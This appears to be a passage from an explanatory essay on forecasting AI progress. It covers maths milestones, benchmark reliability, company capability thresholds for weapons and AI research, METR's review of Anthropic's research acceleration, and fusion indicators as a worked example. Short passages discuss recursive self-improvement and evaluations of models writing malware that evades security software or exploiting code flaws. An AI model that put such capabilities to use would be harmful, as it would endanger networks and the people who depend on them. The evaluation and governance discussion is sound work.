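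FrontierMath problems have known answers, but in early 2026 AI began solving open problems, starting with some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for solving it, as for each of the other six Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

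On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's developers and users certified it the next day.

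### Forecasts and outcomes

Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and concluded that nearly everyone, including him, had expected too little progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
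|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, August 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | a rate of $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium list | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

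Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most experts. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. Most forecasters also underestimated the length of tasks AI could complete, as measured by METR. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

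Some of the cautious forecasts were right. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

These results are not independent tests of the forecasters, because AI improved faster after 2024 than before, and anyone who expected the earlier pace to return would have missed on several questions at once. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, but many came from a panel that had set its questions in advance, so the comparison is much fairer than a collection of well-known mistakes would be.

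Todd gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium standard by December 2027. Like Fermi's 10 per cent for a chain reaction, this was not necessarily a mistake, but the outcome counts against Todd, because someone who said 50 per cent would have given it about seven times the probability. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

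### Why the next milestone looked far away

People were mistaken partly because they misread the scores. Todd admits he thought of a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as a gain of two points, like a rise from 10 to 12, when it is closer to a rise from 10 to 20. For FrontierMath, it helps to look at the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, which is 1 to 49 at a score of 2 per cent, 2 to 3 at 40 per cent, and about 16 to 1 at 94 per cent. This ratio rose at least 33-fold in the 13 months to the end of 2025 and more than 20-fold in the next nine. By this measure, progress was already very fast when the scores were low.

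In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. That was reasonable at the time. Self-driving cars had improved quickly too before rarer failures slowed their progress.

People also tend to judge how far apart two tasks are for a language model by how far apart they are for a human. A gifted teenager can win an Olympiad medal, but most professional mathematicians never solve a famous open problem. Todd expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new insight.

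How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on simple questions, and the types of question that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects in pictures. The contrast may be weaker on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote these to make models fail.

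There was also a reason to discount each new result. The first Erdős problems might have been solved only because no human had tried very hard to solve them, and sometimes a similar solution was already in print. It made sense to check for this, since a problem nobody has attempted may be easy. But the objection did not apply to Navier–Stokes, which mathematicians had worked on for generations.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who respond to each AI achievement by naming a new one that would change their minds. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved a Millennium problem. Someone who named that milestone in advance and then dismissed it has ignored evidence they had said would be strong. Changing the test is reasonable only if it turns out that the old one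 can be passed by an unexpected shortcut.

Proofs have something close to a shortcut, because it is often much easier to check one than to find it. Suppose an AI finds a valid proof in 1 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 500 will succeed with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Unlike the long calculation at the start of the section, where every step had to succeed, a search for a proof needs only one good attempt, which a proof checker such as Lean can pick out. An AI that nearly always fails can therefore solve the problem if it gets enough attempts, and a forecaster who looks only at its success rate on a single try will think it is much further from solving the problem than it is.

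### From mathematics to AI research

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would take at least most of a decade. On 13 November, Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that by 2030 AI would at least match the best experts in every field. Patel's view changed mainly because of the progress in mathematics.

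Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without these abilities. These abilities matter a great deal in mathematics, where proofs are meant partly to deepen human understanding. AI companies mostly want to know which changes make a model train faster or perform better, and they don't need a profound theory to find out. In mathematics, AI tirelessly tries many combinations of existing ideas, and this approach could be even more useful for improving models.

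There is already some evidence that AI speeds up this work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Patel, Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can solve well-defined problems, but weaker evidence that it can improve itself quickly. Lean can check a proof without running an experiment, but researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea for improving it works. If each attempt uses a lot of expensive computing, they may not be able to make 500 attempts.

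In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will start improving itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement above 50 per cent.

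Erdil says their main disagreement is about whether better AI could keep finding better methods with a fixed supply of computing power. An explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easy enough to find, over many rounds, without new chips or much new data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it a high probability. The solution to Navier–Stokes shows what AI could do at one moment but gives little evidence of how fast improvements would build on each other, so it does not settle the question.

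Eleven days after the essay, Patel repeated some earlier doubts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel still maintains that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and thinks it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much a model's best result can leave out. It has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They are in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would get a question right on a single try and how often it would get a whole group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

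| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right if errors were independent and equally likely on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when every answer in a group has to be right. Almost every model could get at least one answer right in nearly every group, so a report of only Flash-Lite's best attempts would make it look nearly as good as Astra.

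The last column, calculated with the rule from the 50-step task, is much too pessimistic. Models get some questions wrong every time and others hardly ever, so their mistakes are concentrated in fewer groups than they would be by chance. On average, repeated failures on the same question account for about half of the shortfall, and inconsistent answers account for the other half. Users can learn to avoid questions the model always gets wrong, but occasional mistakes are harder to plan for.

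More thinking time helps with some tasks more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of mathematical and step-by-step question groups it got completely right rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent, while the share for questions about pictures rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

A low success rate matters most when nobody checks the results. A mathematician can throw away 499 failed proofs, but a company whose AI reads factory gauges may not find out which reading was wrong until something breaks. One proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 500 attempts would therefore be poor evidence that a model is ready to read those gauges.

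The exam exaggerates how unreliable models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 ranked models came out after question collection had ended.

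## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities at AI companies

Companies that build the leading language models want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon before anyone tries to use it that way. They can't test this directly, so they use *proxy tests*, which are small, safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. A company might question a model about laboratory methods, or give it a programming job that takes a person a day. It then compares the results with the capability thresholds in its safety policy. Scores on hard tasks can stay near zero and then rise fast, so a model may fail a test that its successor passes easily.

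### What the policies promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A promise like that needs a measurable threshold, because whether Anthropic has to pause can depend on whether a model has reached it.

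The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background, but the policy gives no figure for significant help. If a model raised a group's chance of success from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, evaluators could describe that as a 50 per cent increase or as one extra success in a hundred attempts, and the definition would not settle whether the help was significant.

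Vague thresholds are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and the standard is demanding for such a young industry. But a company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall.

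Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after that study. It no longer promises to meet its full list of recommended safeguards regardless of what its competitors do, because it thinks that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, but accepts that companies may disagree about what counts as strong.

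### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Written tests of biology are cheap and quick, and leading models outperform experts on some of them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests don't measure the manual skill needed for laboratory work, which nobody can get from reading an answer. The tests also don't measure whether a novice would know what to ask or recognise good advice.

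They therefore ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Of the novices, 77 could use language models and 76 had only the internet. Both groups had the same core tasks. The researchers registered their analysis before they knew which group was which, and independent judges assessed the work.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core set, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

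Because so few people finished, the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect on the main measure. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have produced a significant difference only about one time in four. The probability of a null result is therefore about 0.73 if AI doubles the rate and 0.95 if it makes no difference, so a null result is only weak evidence against a doubling. It is much better evidence against a very large effect, because the trial would almost certainly have detected an increase to 30 per cent.

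Companies had also released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. The trial is a good reason not to treat high scores on written tests as proof that a model helps novices in the laboratory, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

In May 2025, without waiting for such a trial, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the safeguards meant for the lower weapons threshold because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In its September 2026 *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold.

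A trial with novices can't test the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise such a weapon would otherwise require. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such a team to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's August risk report found that its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording is clearer because it specifies whom a model would have to replace, but it is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it when its models may already have met the old one.

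Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a specialist's work has many parts, and a model could do well on tests of most of them for several releases while still lacking one essential ability. A release that added that ability would cross the threshold with little change in its average score.

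### How long a task a model can finish

AI research is easier to test safely than weapons work, because evaluators can give a model the actual job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure. It gives skilled people and models the same large set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and times the people. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's *time horizon* is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

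A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. It does not mean that the model works for five hours or can be relied on for a five-hour job.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

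The first and last of these figures, from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, differ by a factor of 1,440, or between ten and eleven doublings. Someone who checked each year only whether AI could complete a week-long project would have seen it fail for four years.

The measure became much less precise as models approached the limits of the task set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone. If a set has only ten tasks of a certain length, a model that can solve half of all such tasks might easily solve anywhere from two to eight of those ten, so its score barely distinguishes it from a much weaker or stronger model.

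This uncertainty matters for forecasts. Sarma and colleagues proposed several triggers for revising government plans, including AI completing software projects of several weeks. If the target is two working weeks, or 80 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, models starting from 12 hours would reach the target in about 11 months. They would need about one month starting from 66 hours and about 16 months starting from 5.3 hours.

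In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low. METR revised its task set the same month that she made the prediction, but acknowledged that even the new version had relatively few tasks that would challenge the latest models (METR, 2026).

When its own tests were not enough, METR had to rely more on the companies. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, for which Anthropic gave it ten working days of access (METR, 2026).

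### Whether models have good research judgement

METR responded to the shortage by writing harder tasks, including much longer ones and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

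*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published a month earlier, reports stronger research judgement. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or person chooses the experiments and draws the conclusions. The same coding agent runs all the experiments, so programming skill makes no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, they would have matched the best human attempts around mid-2026.

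A difference between the tasks may explain the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn could calculate efficiency only because there was a known result to reach, whereas METR's staff had to decide for themselves whether an evaluation was worth having. Choosing good experiments towards a known goal is a large part of AI research, so TasteVal is strong evidence that models can speed up AI research, but weaker evidence that they can decide what to research.

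### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends mainly on the pace of progress. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". For the latter, the company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and AI's automation of the research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

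Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods triple what each unit of computing can achieve, so that the effective total grows ninefold. At double the rate, a company makes two years of progress in one:

$$9 \times 9 = 81 = 3 \times 27$$

If computing power still triples, the remaining factor of 27 must come from better methods, which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3). Doubling overall progress in this example therefore requires methods to improve three times as fast.

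Researchers must speed up even more than their methods do, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and computing matter about equally to finding better methods, so the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in methods. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers must therefore work about four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because better ideas become harder to find as a company uses up the easy ones.

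Anthropic's employees informally estimated their own gain from AI at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

METR then tried to measure the acceleration. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

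| Method | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

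Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The remaining figures come mostly from well-defined tasks, where models are strongest.

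Public models' scores alone did not clearly show the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores could fit an unchanged rate of progress with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added internal models. One of these, which Anthropic calls Model 2, appeared to be stronger than Mythos, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

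### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

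METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was accurate about the central estimate but gave a false impression of how much room was left, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

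Anthropic's public position changed soon afterwards. In early November Cotra quoted a securities filing in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and argued from METR's findings that the company already had. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

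The policy allows this because the phrase "observe or expect" makes a forecast sufficient. Anthropic and Cotra therefore agreed that the company had met the threshold, although Cotra thought the doubling had already happened and Anthropic relied on its expectation that it would.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Waiting for a test to confirm a capability can mean acting too late. The novice trial took half a year to publish, and METR's assessment took 11 weeks. Sometimes the capability also biases the test. METR had been measuring how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do some tasks with it and some without. METR (2026) reported that by early 2026 more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused probably included many whom AI helped most, so the study probably underestimated the benefit.

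Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose a company needs eight months to improve its security, and the capability it worries about doubles every four months. If the company starts work when the capability reaches the threshold, the capability will be at four times the threshold by the time the work is done. To be ready in time, the company must start when the capability is at a quarter of the threshold, which means acting on a forecast.

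Even an uncertain forecast can justify early safeguards. Suppose they cost 1 million dollars and crossing the threshold without them would cost 20 million. They are then worth having if there is more than a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold before safeguards would otherwise be ready. Rabi made a similar point when Fermi called a ten per cent chance remote.

But announcing that a model or company has met a threshold is different from preparing for it. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies have doubled their rate of progress. If companies announce only what they have observed, 270 of the 300 might announce a doubling, along with 35 of the other 700 by mistake. An outsider who hears an announcement can then be about 89 per cent sure that the doubling has happened. If companies also announce what they expect, 285 of the 300 and 350 of the others might announce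 a doubling, and the outsider can be only about 45 per cent sure. Announcements become less informative in this way for any threshold that companies can meet by expecting to meet it.

Expectations are also hard to check. An evaluator with enough access can dispute a company's measurements, but a forecast about unreleased models rests on plans and data that the company keeps secret. A company could declare early to look responsible or to keep investors from later complaining that it had not warned them. It could also avoid declaring by lowering its forecast slightly. Nothing in Anthropic's filing shows that it did either, and METR's figures make its forecast believable.

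If crossing a threshold required a company to pause, the company would have a strong reason to delay admitting that it had crossed one. Anthropic's current policy instead calls for measures such as better security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports. This gives Anthropic less reason to delay a declaration, but it also makes a declaration a weaker sign that the company is worried enough to slow down.

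One solution would be to separate the warning from the threshold. Anthropic's policy suggests it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and that require less demanding safeguards. A company could then start preparing when it expected a doubling, and say the threshold was met only after it had observed one.

### Evidence or trip wire

An automatic trip wire would remove much of the company's discretion, but whether it went off could depend on how the scores were analysed. Anthropic's August indicator of 1.97 would not have set off a trip wire at 2.0, and neither would METR's AECI estimate, although its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Some other reasonable analyses of the same scores would have, and no safeguard should depend on which analysis a company chooses.

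Sarma and colleagues recommend using indicators as evidence instead. They argue that officials should reassess their assumptions when a trigger is crossed, and that several imperfect signals are more useful than one definitive measure. They note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release, so any single trip wire is likely to stop being useful. At Anthropic, an evaluator using this approach would consider the AECI trend alongside TasteVal, internal data on how much research AI leads, and the models' poor results at designing evaluations. Most of these point towards rapid acceleration. But several rely on Anthropic's own data or on tasks with clear answers, so they are not independent and could be wrong together.

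The approach also leaves room for evasion. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, so outsiders can't predict what evidence would make them act. A company that has promised only to consider the evidence can always say it needs more. Sarma and colleagues want independent organisations to do more of the testing, but think the companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating their research. METR combined the two at Anthropic by examining the company's internal records and reaching its own conclusions. The review exposed the gap between the public and private versions of the August report, but METR didn't publish its criticism until 5 November, nearly three months after the report came out.

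## How to choose and test a progress indicator

Whether a company treats its indicators as trip wires or as evidence, somebody has to decide what to measure. A forecaster can choose a progress indicator and test it in seven steps:

1. Write the threshold as a condition on quantities that somebody can measure.
2. Find which of those quantities is holding progress back now.
3. Check that the indicator moves while the headline feat is still impossible.
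4. Run a negative control, by removing the component under test or replacing it with chance, and see whether the result survives.
5. Check that the small demonstration uses the method that a full-size version would use.
6. Track the requirement as well as the achievement, because both can move.
7. Test the indicator on past data, using only what forecasters knew at the time.

Fusion energy is a good case to practise on. Physicists agree on a formula for the threshold and have decades of measurements to compare with it, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant.

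### A threshold that physicists can measure

In fusion, light nuclei join to form a heavier one and release energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, which turns it into a *plasma*, a gas of charged particles. The goal of "a useful reactor" is too vague to measure in a plasma, so in 1955 the British engineer John Lawson replaced it with a condition on the plasma's density, temperature and how long it holds its heat.

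Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, set out the reasoning. About a fifth of the energy from each fusion goes to a helium nucleus, which can stay in the plasma and heat it. A neutron carries the rest away. Fusion takes two nuclei, so this heating grows with the square of the density, *n*. The heat in the plasma is proportional to density times temperature, *T*, and it leaks out over the *energy confinement time*, *τ_E*. If we ignore the energy lost as radiation, the plasma can keep itself hot when

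$$\frac{n^2\langle\sigma v\rangle\varepsilon_\alpha}{4} \ge \frac{3nT}{\tau_E}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n\tau_E \ge \frac{12T}{\langle\sigma v\rangle\varepsilon_\alpha}$$

Here *ε_α* is the energy of the helium nucleus, and ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. This is a simple form of the *Lawson criterion*, and a plasma that meets it has reached *ignition*.

Multiplying both sides by *T* gives a condition on the *triple product*, *nTτ_E*. Physicists measure these temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. Between about 10 and 20 keV, ⟨*σv*⟩ rises roughly with the square of the temperature, so the triple product needed for ignition hardly changes. With radiation losses included, ignition requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre.

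AI developers rarely have an equation like this, but they can still make a threshold precise. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) say a threshold should be convenient to measure, closely tied to the danger, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it, with any disagreements about the threshold settled before testing starts. One of their examples is a model that could help a programmer at a power company or similar organisation attack their employer. The model would cross the proposed threshold if it produced code that could spread through the network with a high probability of evading standard security software. Evaluators would still have to decide what probability counts as high.

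### Finding what holds progress back

A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds a plasma in place with magnetic fields. The table compares an early Soviet tokamak, the American machine with the record triple product for a tokamak, and the plan for ITER, an international project under construction in France. The figures come from Wurzel and Hsu's *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), which updates their earlier paper.

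| | T-3, 1969 | TFTR, 1995 | ITER, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (keV) | 0.3 | 43 | 20 |
| Nuclei per cubic metre | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| Energy confinement time (seconds) | 0.003 | 0.28 | 3.7 |
| Triple product | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

In 1969, fusion plasma was far too cold for a reactor. By 1995, TFTR's plasma was hotter than a reactor needs, but its confinement time was too short. ITER is designed to run at about half TFTR's temperature but hold heat 13 times as long. A new temperature record after 1995 would therefore have been poor evidence of progress.

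The triple product can hide this change, because a higher temperature raises the product even when it no longer helps. TFTR's record shot had a *gain* of only 0.16, meaning that its fusion power was 16 per cent of the heating power it received. The European tokamak JET reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997 with a triple product about 40 per cent lower. An American experiment called MagLIF, which crushes its fuel with a pulse of current, passed a triple product of 10²¹ in 2018. That would be roughly enough for a tokamak to reach a gain of 1 at 20 keV, but MagLIF's fuel was at 2.6 keV. Wurzel and Hsu therefore advise checking the temperature at which any claimed triple product was achieved.

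### Progress before breakeven

Fusion researchers call a gain of 1 *scientific breakeven*. From 1969 to 1995, the triple product rose about 40,000-fold, while a count of tokamaks that had reached breakeven would have stayed at zero. Generalized logical qubits can also show early progress, but crash rates can't show it while self-driving cars still have safety drivers.

The triple product grew 6,000-fold between 1969 and 1984, doubling about every 1.2 years. Over the next 11 years it rose less than sevenfold, doubling about every four years. No later tokamak in the 2025 update beat the 1995 record.

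Wurzel and Hsu report that people usually blame the slowdown on cost, since each further advance needed a much more expensive machine. ITER's cost has passed $25 billion. Researchers also had other goals, such as the longer pulses that JET's experiments in 2021 and 2023 partly aimed for. One of those experiments released a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy without approaching the record triple product. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that tokamaks had reached a physical limit. ITER and the privately funded SPARC, both designed to beat the triple-product record, had target dates of 2039 and 2027 in the update, both later than originally planned.

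The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of fuel. Between August 2017 and August 2021, its best triple product fell slightly, from 1.7 × 10²² to 1.6 × 10²², while its gain rose from 0.03 to 0.69. Fuel that ignites blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time and so lowers the triple product. The triple product therefore stopped being a useful measure of progress at NIF just as the experiment began to work.

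After ignition, gain is the better indicator. In December 2022 NIF became the first fusion experiment to pass breakeven, producing 3.1 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of 1.5. NIF reached a gain of 2.4 in February 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025, when a shot released 8.6 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, says the April 2025 shot repeated a design that had released 5 MJ, and credits the improvement to a better target and better laser delivery. Forecasters should decide in advance when to switch indicators, so that a sensible change doesn't look like an excuse.

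### Neutrons from the wrong process

Some of the earliest fusion experiments were *Z-pinches*, which squeeze a plasma by passing a current through it. They produced neutrons, which seemed to show that the plasma was hot enough for fusion. Nuclei were fusing, but mainly because instabilities had accelerated some of them into others. According to Wurzel and Hsu, that process could not have scaled up to breakeven.

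A negative control would not have revealed the problem. The experimenters could have checked whether the neutrons came from fusion by refilling the machine with ordinary hydrogen, which hardly fuses under these conditions. The neutrons did come from fusion, so they would have disappeared and the experiment would have passed. To find out whether heat was causing the fusion, physicists can compare the energies of neutrons leaving in different directions. The energies are nearly the same in every direction if the fusion comes from a hot plasma, but differ if it comes from a beam of fast nuclei.

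The QDay Prize entry failed the first check, since a random number generator could replace its quantum computer. A demonstration has to pass both checks, because a component can be essential to a small result and still be useless at full size.

AI tests have similar problems. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model must exploit a security flaw in some code to obtain a hidden piece of text. If the flaw was in the model's training data or has been published online, the model may recall it or look it up, so a pass does not show that it can discover new flaws. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online. Evaluators could use new, unpublished flaws and run the test both with and without internet access. AI proxy tests for weapons have a similar weakness when they use a written exam in place of laboratory work.

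### A requirement that grew two-thousandfold

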